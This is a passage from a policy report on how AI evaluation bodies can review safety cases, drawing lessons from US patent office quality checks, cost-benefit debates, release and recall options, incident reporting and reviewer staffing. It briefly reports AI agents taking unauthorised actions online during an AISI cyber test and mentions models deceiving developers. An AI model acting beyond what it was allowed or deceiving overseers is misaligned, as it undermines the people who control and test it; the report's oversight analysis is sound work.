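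The same arithmetic applies to a safety case whose conclusion requires several claims to all be true. The table shows the chance that every claim holds, assuming they fail independently.

| Chance that each claim is true | 4 necessary claims | 8 necessary claims | 20 necessary claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | 92% | 82% |
| 95% | 81% | 66% | 36% |
| 90% | 66% | 43% | 12% |

A reviewer who is 95 percent confident in each of an argument's eight claims could reasonably accept every claim and still have only a two-in-three chance that the argument holds. To be 95 percent sure of the whole argument, the reviewer would need about 99.4 percent confidence in each claim.

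Real claims are rarely independent. If the same faulty test supports several of them, they tend to be false together, and the chance that all are true is higher than in the table. Some claims are alternatives, so only one of them needs to be true. If either of two safeguards would prevent the harm, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of failing, the chance that both fail is only 1 percent. Reviewers therefore have to work out which claims are necessary and which are alternatives before combining the numbers.

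The same multiplication applies to the reviewers' own work. If a body judges each of a case's eight sections correctly 95 percent of the time, it could report 95 percent accuracy and still make at least one mistake in a third of its cases.

### Checking only the bad news

The quality assurance unit sometimes reopens its completed reviews. Between fiscal 2021 and May 2024, it changed the outcomes of 41 reviews, not counting corrections of technical mistakes. In 39 of them, the change turned a failed office action into a passing one.

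These changes hardly affected the published figures. The unit completed roughly 44,000 reviews in that time, so 39 reversals would raise the compliance rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The Inspector General also found no fraud. But the unit recorded no reason for 30 of the 41 changes. It should keep better records, because the office uses the resulting figures to help decide managers' bonuses.

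The larger problem is that the office checks critical findings far more than favourable ones. When a quality reviewer finds a legal error, the reviewer's supervisor, the examiner's supervisor and another specialist all review the finding. If the examiner's department disputes it, a panel may review it too. No rule required anyone to check favourable findings, which were about 82 percent of the total. The unit couldn't give the Inspector General evidence of a single supervisory review of a favourable finding from fiscal 2021 to 2023.

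Rechecking only the reviewers' objections can make a quality figure less accurate, even if every correction is right. Suppose 200 of 1,000 office actions contain an error. The reviewers find 150 of these and wrongly object to 20 good actions, so they report an error rate of 17 percent. A perfect recheck of their objections removes the 20 false ones and lowers the reported rate to 15 percent, further from the true rate of 20 percent. Finding the 50 missed errors would require rechecking the actions that the reviewers approved.

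The office argues that critical findings deserve more attention because they mean two experienced people disagree, whereas favourable findings mean they agree. That is a fair way to use scarce time. But the quality reviewer knows what the examiner decided, and both may have missed the same document. The office also has a policy against raising new objections once the unit has shared a review with the examiner's department. The department has little reason to report a missed error, because doing so would lower its own score.

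The unit's procedure for finding unusually lenient reviewers couldn't work. It audited a reviewer only if their rate of critical findings was more than three standard deviations from the average. For obviousness, the average was about 11 percent. If the standard deviation were five points, for example, a lenient reviewer's rate would have to be below minus 4 percent to trigger an audit, which is impossible. One reviewer found obviousness errors in only 3 of 231 office actions, when the average rate would have given about 25. Luck can't plausibly explain this, though an easier field of technology might explain part of it. Eight of the 62 reviewers had significantly low rates in at least two of the three years, and the unit audited none of them.

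The office also compares its figures with a survey of patent lawyers. According to a USPTO filing, the response rate in summer 2025 was below 25 percent, and from fiscal 2026 the survey uses volunteers instead of a rotating sample. Volunteers may have stronger opinions than other lawyers, and lawyers who represent applicants are more likely to complain about a wrongful rejection than about a patent their client should not have received.

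An AI evaluation body would face the same imbalance, because a developer will dispute unfair criticism but not undeserved approval. The body could correct for this by rechecking equal shares of the steps of argument its reviewers accepted and those they rejected. Each year, for example, a colleague could reopen a random tenth of each group.

### Known errors left in place

A quality check also has to lead to corrections. The Inspector General randomly sampled 65 office actions in which the quality assurance unit had found an error. Supervisors had left 35.4 percent of these errors uncorrected, and for 78.4 percent (weighted by type of error) there was no evidence that anyone had coached the examiner. Because the sample was small, the share of uncorrected errors could be anywhere from about 26 to 45 percent. The sample covered only continuing applications, so the rate for other applications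 may differ.

Departments told the auditors that some errors no longer mattered because the applicant had since amended or cancelled the claim. But a wrongful rejection may still matter, because the applicant may have given up part of the patent in response to it.

Disagreement doesn't explain most of the inaction either. Of the 23 uncorrected office actions, 11 broke one of the four main requirements, and the department had agreed there was an error in eight of those. The computer system automatically holds back a patent when the unit finds such an error, but any manager in the department can remove the hold without correcting anything.

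The office said that supervisors regularly coach examiners without recording it, and that supervisors entered more than 68,000 reviews in its tracking system in fiscal 2023. A missing record doesn't prove that no coaching took place, so the true share without coaching is probably below 78.4 percent. But 68,000 reviews is only about seven or eight per examiner, roughly what the required eight a year would produce anyway. The total is therefore weak evidence that supervisors followed up on the errors the unit had found.

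General training can be a slow substitute for coaching. The sample included 13 errors about obviousness for which there was no evidence that the examiner had been coached, four of them from fiscal 2021. The office gave agency-wide training on these errors in fiscal 2024.

The annual performance report left out some errors. One was double patenting, which means giving an owner a second patent on the same invention or an obvious variation of it. According to the Inspector General, the unit found this error in about 8 percent of office actions on continuing applications, and including it would have raised the error rate for those actions from about 17 to 25 percent. The office had left double patenting out when it designed its measures around 2016 because it accounted for only about a tenth of rejections. The office has since pointed out that data linked from the report include these errors,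 but few readers will follow the link and add up the figures.

An AI evaluation body should expect its list of measured errors to go out of date even faster, because developers will rely on new kinds of argument as models improve. It could also assign each confirmed error an owner and a deadline, and have someone outside the team decide when it is closed.

### Reforms without a test

The patent office has tried many ways to improve examination but often can't tell whether they worked. GAO looked at 14 pilot programmes. All had clear objectives, 12 had a proper plan for collecting data, and eight had a full plan for evaluating the results. Only three had clear criteria for deciding whether to expand the programme, and seven had none. One pilot began in 2005 and was still running, although the office had no records of its data or evaluation and everyone who started it had left.

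The office objected that many of these programmes weren't experiments. Some gave faster examination to certain inventions, such as cancer treatments, and one was a temporary response to the pandemic. The objection is fair for those programmes, and the office said it would consider renaming them. GAO also relied on the office's questionnaire answers and documents, so poor record-keeping could make a programme look worse than it was. But running a pilot for 20 years without records is poor management, even if the office calls it something else.

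The changes for fiscal 2026 will be hard to evaluate too. According to the USPTO, supervisors now check every first office action by examiners with signing authority before the office mails it. They look at the main claims and any others the examiner wants to allow. An examiner can't choose which first actions the supervisor sees, and the supervisor can correct an error before the applicant spends money responding. But the check doesn't cover later actions, and many patents come from those, after the applicant has amended the claims.

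If a supervisor has ten senior examiners who each write 66 first actions a year, spending 20 minutes checking each action takes 220 hours, more than five working weeks. The supervisor must also do twice as many in-depth reviews as before. Robertson (2025), in *As USPTO raises production goals, examiners’ quality concerns grow*, reports that some examiners expect patent quality to slip under the new plan.

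The office raised output targets when it added the extra checks, so a change in quality won't show how much the checks helped. Even if quality stays the same, the checks may have offset damage from the higher targets. As with the extra examination time in 2019, starting with only some art units would have separated the two effects.

The USPTO is also directing additional quality reviews at areas of examination whose statistics differ most from the norm. This could uncover real problems, but it could also push examiners towards the average, even where the average is too lenient. A strict examiner who is right would attract as much attention as a careless one. The office acknowledges that statistics alone don't determine quality, so the effect of these reviews depends largely on what reviewers do when they find an outlier.

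The office agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations and all six of the Inspector General's. GAO still listed all eight of its recommendations as open after reissuing its report in September 2025.

### Scoring reviews when nobody knows the answer

An AI evaluation body may never learn which of its approvals were wrong, so it can't measure its quality just by counting them. It would learn very little by waiting for incidents. Suppose it wrongly approved 20 models, each with an independent 10 percent chance of causing an incident that the body could trace back to its decision. There would still be a 12 percent chance of no such incident.

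Having two teams review the same safety case separately gives results sooner. Besides showing how often the teams disagree, this blind double review can show roughly how many flaws both of them missed. Each team lists the flaws it finds, and the overlap between the lists gives an estimate of the total, by the same method that biologists use to count fish in a lake:

estimated flaws = flaws found by team A × flaws found by team B ÷ flaws found by both

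If team A finds 12 flaws, team B finds 10, and eight are on both lists, the estimated total is 15. Together the teams found 14, so they probably missed about one. If only four are on both lists, the estimated total is 30. The teams found 18 of those and probably missed about 12.

The formula assumes that the teams search independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find, but neither is quite true. Both teams will find the obvious flaws, and people who trained together will overlook the same subtle ones, so the estimate is usually too low and is best treated as a minimum. Reviewing four of 20 cases twice would add about a fifth to the review work.

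A review body can measure what both teams miss by planting flaws in a safety case, because someone then knows the answer in advance. Airports test their security staff this way by adding images of fake weapons to the X-rays of real bags. A colleague could replace a test result with one from an older model, delete a failed run, or widen a claim beyond what the evidence supports. Using old safety cases carries the least risk. If the body uses a live one, somebody outside the team must keep a list of the changes and undo them before the verdict.

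Some of the test cases should contain no planted flaws, or a team could get a perfect score by objecting to everything. The planted flaws also have to be realistic, because clumsily invented ones are easier to spot than real mistakes, so the body should reuse flaws from earlier cases where it can. It also needs many flaws. If reviewers find 16 of 20, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 56 to 94 percent. Reliably distinguishing a detection rate of 80 percent from one of 90 percent would take about 200 flaws in each group, which a small body could collect only over several years or together with other institutes.

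Reviewers could also make forecasts that resolve within months. For example, a reviewer might give a 20 percent chance that outsiders will get past a certain safeguard within three months of release. The Brier score measures how good such forecasts are:

score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Five forecasts for each of 20 cases would give 100 forecasts a year, far more data than 20 verdicts. A reviewer who is often confident and wrong about small failures deserves less trust on catastrophes, though forecasting small failures well doesn't guarantee good judgement about catastrophes.

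### When the evaluator makes the mistake

The UK institute, AISI, has published some of its own mistakes. In December, its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing hacking ability. The two models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI disclosed that a set-up error had given the models more initial access than it intended. It had also switched off the models' safeguards on purpose, and the network had no active defenders.

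The error makes the result less certain, because the models might have succeeded less often without the extra access. The result still has value. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access and still failed, the newer models are clearly more capable. Repeating some runs with the intended access would show how much the error mattered.

This test also had no known solution, because AISI deliberately planted no way into the network. That made the test more realistic, but when a model fails, evaluators can't tell whether it was too weak or there was no way in. A test with a planted weakness avoids this problem but is less realistic, so a body probably needs both kinds.

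AISI had disclosed a more serious problem in August, after AI agents took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test. AISI said it was comparing an existing range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs, and had given the agents internet access to make the test realistic. Comparing two tests is a useful quality check, because if the same models rank differently on each, at least one test may not measure what its designers intended. CyberScoop reports that AISI said its design choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour, though the models had also gone further than it anticipated. According to the legal news service Out-Law, AISI had not told the agents what they were prohibited from doing online. AISI stopped the tests, and in October it published an update on its security changes and the remaining work.

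Other evaluators can use these disclosures to check their own tests for the same faults. The disclosures don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many similar mistakes went unnoticed. Ranking AISI below a body that has disclosed nothing would be unfair, since that body may not have looked for mistakes. Evaluators could publish how many test set-ups they rechecked and how many of those were faulty.

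Evaluators should recheck low capability scores as carefully as high ones. If a set-up error makes a model look too capable, the developer has good reason to complain, and the evaluators will probably investigate the surprising score themselves. But if a broken tool makes a dangerous model look harmless, the developer gets the result it wanted and may never ask for a second test.

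## Checking before approval or correcting afterwards

A review body can let some errors through if somebody corrects them later. US patent law relies on later correction by letting competitors challenge a granted patent in court or before the patent office's own tribunal. If such correction is cheap and catches most errors, examiners can reasonably spend less time on each application.

### The argument for light examination

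Lemley (2001), in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, argued that the US patent office is right to examine quickly because most patents never matter to anyone except their owners. Owners let nearly two-thirds of patents lapse early by not paying renewal fees. Only about 1.5 percent of patents lead to a lawsuit, and fewer than 0.2 percent go to trial. Lemley guessed that owners litigate or license about 5 percent. More careful examination would mostly be spent on the other 95 percent, so it's cheaper to let courts look closely at the few patents people fight over. "Rational ignorance" is the economists' term for not buying information that costs more than it is worth.

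Lemley supported this with a rough calculation of what would happen if examiners had 36 hours per application instead of 18.

| Per year | 18 hours | 36 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Original applications | 196,900 at $20,000 | 177,200 at $30,000 |
| Continuing applications | 78,100 at $5,000 | 70,300 at $7,500 |
| Total cost of seeking patents | $4.33 billion | $5.85 billion |
| Patents issued | 150,000 | 135,000 |
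| Cost of lawsuits | $2.1 billion | $1.89 billion |
| Cost of licensing outside court | $524 million | $472 million |

Applicants would pay $1.52 billion more, and companies would save $262 million on lawsuits and licences, so each dollar saved would cost almost six.

Lemley had survey data on what lawsuits cost but assumed that doubling examiners' hours would make each application 50 percent more expensive, through higher fees and more work for lawyers, and would prevent 10 percent of patents. Even if the extra hours stopped 46 percent of patents, the share that courts were finding invalid in the cases they decided, the saving would be only $1.21 billion. Lawsuits and licensing would have to fall by 58 percent for the savings to cover the cost of the extra hours.

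Bad patents also do harm outside court. Some companies pay a royalty because it is cheaper than a lawsuit, and Lemley put the avoidable part of these payments at no more than $443 million a year. Adding that to the $262 million doesn't change the conclusion. Lemley found delay harder to dismiss. Final court rulings on validity came an average of 8.6 years after the patent was issued, leaving competitors uncertain until then. Lemley called this a valid objection, but replied that longer examination would delay all 275,000 applications to avoid lawsuits over a few hundred patents.

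### Which assumptions decide the answer

Frakes and Wasserman (2019), in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, replaced Lemley's guesses with estimates from 3.9 million applications. They again used the promotions that cut examiners' hours per application. They estimate that doubling those hours would reduce patents by 27 percent and lawsuits by 44 percent.

Applications that examiners handled at grade 14 led to lawsuits 78 percent more often than those handled at grade 7, which is more than the higher grant rate alone would explain. Lemley had instead assumed that lawsuits would fall only as much as patents. In a separate chapter, Frakes and Wasserman (2019) found that invalid patents are substantially more likely to end up in court than valid ones.

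They estimate that doubling the hours would cost $660 million a year in pay and other staff expenses. They also estimate that it would save $904 million, made up of $491 million on lawsuits, $112 million on challenges before the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, and $301 million on applicants' legal fees.

Lemley's result reverses only when both sides of the calculation change. The table combines the two sets of assumptions. The larger saving comes from applying the new percentage reductions, 44 percent for lawsuits and 27 percent for licensing, to Lemley's own totals.

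| | Lemley's cost ($1.52 billion) | Frakes and Wasserman's cost ($660 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Lemley's saving ($262 million) | Loses $1.26 billion | Loses $0.40 billion |
| Larger saving ($1.07 billion) | Loses $0.45 billion | Gains $0.41 billion |

This mixes prices and caseloads from different years, so only the pattern means much. Justifying the extra hours requires both better estimates of how many bad patents they would stop and a much lower cost to applicants than Lemley assumed.

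Frakes and Wasserman also claim that applicants would save $301 million in legal fees. Without that saving, the benefits come to $603 million, slightly less than the cost. They base the saving on an estimate that doubling examiners' hours would remove 0.56 rounds of argument per application, because rushed examiners write poor rejections and have to redo them. *Senator Tillis Questions for Professor Wasserman* puts the saving at $602 million using the same estimate, at $2,500 a round for 430,000 applications, so the published comparison counts only half of it. But the estimate fits poorly with the evidence that senior examiners, who have the fewest hours, allow more applications without any rejection. It also leaves out applications with three or more office actions.

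There is better evidence against Lemley's assumption that legal fees would rise. The patent office gave all examiners two more hours per application in 2010, and the typical charge for answering a rejection stayed flat or fell slightly between 2008 and 2012. A weak economy may have held charges down, and two extra hours is a much smaller change than doubling examination time.

A reviewer on the legal site Jotwell doubts that the office could hire so many additional examiners of similar quality, and notes that $660 million looks low next to the nearly $3 billion the office budgets for patents. But Frakes and Wasserman also left the higher prices and blocked competition that bad patents cause out of their estimate of the benefits. Dividing $660 million by the roughly 80,000 patents that doubling would prevent gives about $8,250 each. If those patents are mostly bad and cost society more than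 that on average, the extra hours are worth paying for. This seems likely, since a single lawsuit costs far more, but the calculation supports a gradual increase better than an immediate doubling.

### What more time would do for drug patents

Drug patents can be studied more closely because an official US list, the Orange Book, shows which patents protect which approved drugs. In *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, Frakes and Wasserman (2020) separated patents on a drug's active ingredient from "secondary" patents on later features, such as a slow-release capsule. Secondary patents expire later and can keep cheap generic copies off the market longer.

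An examiner can search for a chemical structure fairly quickly, but needs more time to work out whether a slow-release version of a known drug was obvious. A shortage of time should therefore lower the quality of secondary patents, such as those on slow-release versions, more than that of patents on active ingredients, and it did. The share of an examiner's secondary patents that the European Patent Office (EPO) allowed was 9.7 percentage points lower in the year after a promotion than in the year before. For active ingredients the drop was 2.3 points, which could be chance. Quality was steady before the promotion, dropped when it took effect, and rose gradually over the following quarters.

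Promotion changes more than an examiner's hours, so Frakes and Wasserman looked for other signs that time was the cause. The drop was smaller when the EPO had acted first and the American examiner could use its search report. After examiners received two extra hours in 2010 with no change in rank, more secondary patents succeeded in Europe, while patents on active ingredients showed no such change. The main comparison uses only 948 secondary patents, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but these checks make a shortage of time the most plausible explanation.

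They then estimated that giving examiners 50 percent more time for the roughly 23,400 secondary drug applications filed each year would cost about $20 million and save $32.2 million on lawsuits. The saving could range from about $4 million to $47 million, so lower legal fees alone might not offset the cost.

Earlier competition from generic drugs matters much more. With fewer bad patents, the last patent on an average drug would expire 162 days sooner. Generic makers would have gained 68 percent of that time through lawsuits anyway, which leaves 52 days. Over 119 new drugs a year, that adds up to 16.9 years of earlier competition. If generics halve the price of a drug with annual sales of $748 million, buyers save $374 million for each of those years, or $6.3 billion in total. Because the savings come about 14 years later, they are worth $3.9 billion today.

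Most of the $3.9 billion is money that drug companies would lose and buyers would gain. The net gain from more people using the drugs is only about $90 million, though that is still more than four times the cost. Lower profits could also discourage research. One year of the reform could mean 0.15 to 1.1 fewer new drugs, depending on which earlier study is right. At the higher figure, the buyers' gain would disappear if each lost drug was worth about $3.5 billion to society. Frakes and Wasserman leave open whether such losses would outweigh the gains, so their evidence that more time improves drug patents is good, but their evidence that society gains overall is weaker.

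The 68 percent is also a rare measure of how well later correction works. Generic makers can earn a great deal by defeating a bad patent, and US law gives them a special procedure for challenging it. Even so, about a third of the delay would remain, partly because perhaps half of the challenges end in a settlement, and many settlements keep the generic off the market for longer. Other industries have weaker incentives to challenge patents, so their courts probably correct less.

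### Who corrects a bad patent

A company can challenge a patent in court, where it needs clear and convincing evidence, or before the Board, where it only has to show that the patent is more likely invalid than not. GAO cites a 40 percent invalidity rate for litigated patents, but that rate is little help in estimating how many bad patents never reach a judge.

Most challengers act only when they are already in a dispute. More than 80 percent of Board challenges run alongside a lawsuit in which the same company disputes the patent's validity, according to a patent office figure in C4IP's *Revision to Rules of Practice Before the PTAB* (2026). 54 percent of petitions target a patent that also faces other petitions. C4IP, which campaigns for stronger patent rights, sees these repeat petitions as a burden on small inventors, but they may also mean that valuable patents have many opponents. Either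 way, most patents get no scrutiny because challenges are concentrated on a few.

Challengers also have less at stake than patent owners. Farrell and Merges criticised Lemley's argument on this ground in 2004, writing of a "grave imbalance of incentives", according to IPBiz's *Further criticism of Lemley's "rational ignorance" at the USPTO* (2004). If a bad patent costs five competitors $1 million each in royalties and a lawsuit would cost $2 million, the five would together gain $3 million by suing. But a competitor that sues alone pays $2 million to save $1 million, and the other four benefit for free. The owner, who stands to lose all $5 million, can afford to spend much more on winning.

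In 2025 the patent office tried to move challenges earlier. Its acting director, Coke Morgan Stewart, urged companies to send prior art to the examiner while an application is pending, or to use a review available in the first nine months after a patent is granted. IPWatchdog's *Stewart Says USPTO Wants Early Validity Challenges, Not Late IPRs* (2025) reports that companies seldom use either route. Stewart also said that challenges to patents in force for 10 or 15 years may not be the best cases for the Board to take.

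Companies have good reasons to wait before challenging a patent, even though earlier correction would be better for everyone who has to plan around it. A competitor often doesn't know which of thousands of applications will affect it, and if it reveals its best document early, the applicant can rewrite the claims around that document. Restricting late challenges doesn't remove these reasons.

Challenges before the Board fell sharply at the end of 2025, after the office had discouraged them, according to Law360's *PTAB Filings Crashed After Squires And Stewart's Shake-Ups*. Stewart's successor, John Squires, had also taken over deciding which challenges go ahead. Quinn (2026), in *Squires Returns Merits-Based Institution to PTAB Judges*, reports that the Board's judges got this decision back on 16 November 2026. Meanwhile, to reduce its backlog, the office was rewarding examiners for extra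 output, and senators asked whether this had lowered quality, according to Law360's *Squires Confirms PTAB Judges Will Resume Institution Calls*. Lemley's argument for quick examination assumes that later challenges stay available, so an office that restricts them should give its examiners more time.

### Models that a developer can withdraw

Light review before approval is reasonable if errors are discovered later, somebody has a reason to challenge them, and correcting them undoes most of the harm. The case for it is stronger if most files don't matter, which is Lemley's starting point.

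AI evaluation bodies don't have that advantage. The patent office can't tell in advance which applications will turn out to be important. The drug reform would give examiners extra time on 23,400 applications a year, although only about 400 become secondary patents on the official list. An AI evaluation body with 10 to 30 files a year knows that nearly all of them describe models that many people will use, so it wouldn't waste much by reviewing each one carefully.

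How well later correction works depends on how the developer releases the model. A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block accounts, add filters or switch the model off within hours. Lighter review is defensible for faults that show up quickly and do limited damage, such as giving poor legal advice.

But switching off a model only prevents further harm. If people have 100 million conversations with it a day and one in a million helps someone do something seriously harmful, 1,500 such conversations take place in 15 days. Anyone who has already obtained instructions for a weapon keeps them. The developer may also hesitate to switch the model off, because doing so would hurt customers who have built products on it.

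A company accused of patent infringement knows which patent is hurting it and can challenge that patent in court. Nobody harmed by an AI model is in quite the same position. The victim of a cyberattack may never learn that a model helped the attacker, let alone which one. The developer's records might reveal this, but the developer has the most to lose from the discovery. An evaluation body that relies on later correction therefore needs access to those records, and it needs staff to keep examining models after launch.

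### Models that nobody can recall

The Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. Anyone who downloaded them can run the model without Moonshot's knowledge, pass on copies and train it to ignore its safeguards. If someone finds a dangerous ability in the model next year, Moonshot can stop distributing the weights but can't delete the copies people already have.

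Publishing weights helps people find some errors, because independent researchers can test the model without permission and nobody can cut off their access after a harsh report. But no company sees how people use the copies, so misuse is harder to notice. And when researchers discover a serious fault, they can only warn people and help them prepare. Most users will eventually move to better models, but someone who wants a particular dangerous ability can keep the old one.

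Reviewers of an open-weight model have to consider what people could do with it over several years, with better tools and additional training. The case for careful review before release is strongest for these models because later correction can't make up for a mistake.

Developers could make this easier by hosting a model first and publishing its weights later, as Moonshot did. An evaluation body could do a lighter review before the first step and a much more thorough one before the second. Misuse during the hosted period would provide evidence that laboratory tests can't. The 12 days between Moonshot's two steps would be too short for this, and a few months would be more useful.

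However, a British or American body can't make a Chinese developer wait. It may only be able to test the model's weights as soon as they are released and warn the people most at risk, such as hospitals or the maintainers of widely used software. It should keep some staff free for this, because it can't control the release date.

### Incident reports

Two sets of reporting duties already apply to developers of advanced models. California's SB 53 requires them to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for a first report that depend on the harm:

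| Incident under the EU Code | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

These duties help reveal errors, but they depend on the developer noticing them. Anthropic did not find its January cybersecurity incident until August 2026, and a deadline that runs from discovery does not shorten that seven-month delay.

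The definitions also leave out many warning signs. California's definition covers catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries after a theft of model weights or a loss of control, and models that deceive their developer in ways that make a catastrophe materially more likely. A model that breaks into a company's computers without hurting anyone would probably not qualify. Aviation regulators also collect reports of near misses, because accidents alone are too rare to learn enough from. AI evaluation bodies have even fewer cases, so they need near-miss reports more.

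Members of the public can also report incidents to the Californian office, which helps when the developer hasn't noticed a problem or doesn't want to look for one. For open-weight models, outsiders may be the only source of reports. An evaluation body therefore needs people who can investigate these reports, work out which model was involved and reproduce the behaviour. If reports only go into an annual summary, they arrive too late for anyone to act on them.

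### What waiting costs

Careful review before release delays a system's benefits, and that loss doesn't appear in the evaluation body's budget. If a new system would save 1,000 lives a year, for instance by helping doctors notice diseases earlier, a 30-day delay leads to about 82 deaths. If the review also has a one in 1,000 chance of stopping a release that would kill 100,000 people, it prevents 100 deaths on average, slightly more than the delay causes.

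Now suppose that the developer hosts the model and could prevent 90 percent of those deaths by withdrawing it in time. The review then saves only 10 lives on average, while the 30-day wait results in 80 deaths. If the developer publishes the weights, withdrawing the model prevents none of the deaths, so the review still saves 100 lives on average. With these invented numbers, the wait is worthwhile for an open-weight model but not for a hosted one.

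The example probably exaggerates the harm from waiting, because people can keep using older models in the meantime and lose only the improvement. It also ignores differences in how reversible harms are. An engineered disease could keep spreading long after the developer withdrew the model that helped create it, so a hosted model capable of giving such help needs almost as much care before release as an open-weight one.

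More review also doesn't require a longer wait. Frakes and Wasserman assumed that the patent office would hire enough people to spend 50 percent more time on each drug application and still decide as many. An AI evaluation body can start its review while the developer prepares the launch, and let the developer release the harmless parts first. A hospital could then use the model to read scans while reviewers finish testing what it can do in a biology laboratory.

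## How many reviewers an AI evaluation body needs

An evaluation body needs enough people to review models thoroughly without delaying their launch. The existing bodies are small, and much of their work does not involve reviewing safety cases.

### Staff, pay and budgets

The British AI Security Institute (AISI) said in October 2026 that it had over 100 technical staff and was "scaling quickly". In June it reported funding of £66 million per financial year. The government is adding £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If spread over three years, for example, that would raise AISI's annual budget by about 60 percent.

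Most job offers at the AI Security Institute are between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, according to its *Expression of Interest*, an open job advertisement from August. Much of this is a technical allowance on top of the base salary. At the highest level, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. Leading developers still pay senior researchers several times as much.

In October the AI Security Institute's *Current openings* listed eight jobs, four of which were only invitations to express interest. That is a short list for an organisation that wants to grow quickly, though it may hire in rounds. None of the job titles mentions safety cases.

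The figures for the other two bodies are older and rougher. The European Commission said in 2025, before the EU AI Office's enforcement powers began, that the office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators. Only some of them worked on the most advanced models. In the United States, Congress allowed up to $10 million in fiscal 2024 for the predecessor of today's centre.

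### An average year

For an ordinary workload, a body can work out its staffing with

reviewers = cases × hours per reviewer per case × reviewers per case ÷ hours each reviewer has for review

For the last term, the patent examiners' 1,600 hours a year (77 percent of paid time, after leave and training) can serve as a starting point. The other inputs here are only illustrative: 30 cases a year, three reviewers per case and 400 hours for each reviewer. The result is

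30 × 400 × 3 ÷ 1,600 = 22.5

or 23 people. Each case gets 1,200 hours, about 60 times as much as an average patent application.

The 400 hours are a guess, and the staffing estimate depends heavily on such guesses. The body needs two or three people if it has 10 cases, with two reviewers spending 200 hours each per case, but 75 people if it has 30 cases, with five reviewers spending 800 hours each. A new body should record how long its first reviews take and what work it had to leave out, then recalculate after a year.

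Reviewers at an AI evaluation body will probably have less than 1,600 hours a year each for review. Patent examiners do little besides examine, whereas AI reviewers also have to build tests, keep up with research and brief ministers. If these other duties leave only half of their paid time for review, the body needs 35 people instead of 23.

In Britain, taking staff away from other work would be a bigger obstacle than paying their salaries. A reviewer in the middle of AISI's pay range earns about £110,000, plus a pension contribution of about £18,000. If taxes and overheads bring the total to £150,000 each, 23 reviewers would cost about £3.5 million a year before computing, or 5 percent of the £66 million budget. But 23 people are almost a quarter of AISI's technical staff, and moving them to safety cases would leave fewer people for research and testing. For an American centre with $10 million,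 the same team would use nearly half the budget.

### When six cases arrive together

The calculation so far assumes that cases arrive evenly. If six arrive in the same week and the body has four weeks to review them, they need 7,200 hours of work. Each reviewer has about 123 hours in that time (77 percent of four 40-hour weeks), so the body needs about 58 reviewers.

With only 23 reviewers, it can give each case about 470 hours instead of 1,200. They would have enough hours over the whole year, 36,800 against the 36,000 that the 30 cases need. But six models would each get less than 40 percent of the planned review, and under today's rules they would go on sale unless somebody objected. Staffing for the average workload would recreate the time pressure that makes patent examiners grant more patents, in the weeks when the most models are coming out.

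Six cases at once is plausible. If 30 cases arrived at random over a year divided into 13 four-week periods, about one year in three would include a period with at least six. Real launches probably cluster more than that, because developers respond to their competitors.

The patent office can staff for its average workload because it makes applicants wait. Squires (2026), in *Oversight of the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, told Congress that the office had 788,229 unexamined applications at the end of fiscal 2025. By February 2026, the average wait for a first office action was about 22 months. According to USPTO, each examiner gets roughly two months of work at a time. When more applications arrive, the queue gets longer and the hours per application can stay the same. An AI evaluation body with a fixed window has no queue, so when its workload rises it has to reduce the hours per evaluation.

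Hiring 58 people also wouldn't provide the review that the formula describes. A reviewer with about 31 hours a week for review needs 13 weeks to spend 400 hours on a case. To fit three reviewers' work into four weeks, the body would have to divide each case among almost ten people, and nobody would have time to master the whole argument. The number of pairs who need to compare notes would rise from three to 45, and faults that lie between two people's subjects would be easier to miss.

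### Ways to handle the peak

The table shows how many people the six cases would need under different arrangements. It leaves out any other cases that arrive in the meantime.

| Arrangement | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|
| Four-week window | 58 |
| Four weeks, with leave and training postponed | 45 |
| Window extended to eight weeks | 29 |
| Half of the work done before a four-week window | 29 |
| Half done beforehand and a six-week window | 20 |

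Keeping enough reserve staff for the worst month means employing 35 more people, for about £5.3 million a year. In other months they could build tests, re-examine models already on the market or repeat some reviews as a quality check, as long as that work can stop for a month. AISI could also train some of its researchers as reserves, but people who review a safety case only once every two years will be slow at it, so each should probably work on at least one ordinary case a year.

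A body could also borrow staff from another country's institute, subject to conflict-of-interest rules, or use its findings. The US patent office (USPTO) can speed up its examination of an application when a foreign office has already found the claims allowable. It receives about 8,500 such applications a year and, for fiscal 2026, cut the credit for examining one from 2 counts to 1.5. A saving of a quarter would reduce the 58 people to 44. But examiners allow these applications at the first action about twice as often as others. The applications may be better, or examiners may trust the foreign office too much, in which case the second review adds little.

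A right to extend the window is the easiest option for the body but the hardest on developers. If the 23 reviewers did nothing else, they would need about ten weeks for the six cases. If the year's other 24 cases arrived evenly over the remaining 48 weeks, the team would need about 40 weeks after the first month to catch up. A developer that submits its safety case in the autumn could be delayed because six others submitted theirs in the spring. Extensions are useful for a few weeks, but they can't replace staff.

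If the body handles cases in order of arrival, developers have a reason to submit unfinished safety cases to hold a place in the queue. To avoid this, the body could start the review period only once a case is complete, and extend every open review period by the same amount when more than three cases are open.

Earlier access improves quality the most, because it is the only one of these remedies that gives three people time to understand a whole case without delaying the launch. They could start nine weeks before a four-week window by reading the developer's test plans, inspecting its safeguards and trying an earlier version of the model. Some of this work would be wasted when the model changed. If reviewers had to repeat a fifth of it within the window, the body would need 35 people at its peak instead of 29, still far fewer than 58. It would also need good security, because developers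 would have to reveal unreleased products months in advance.

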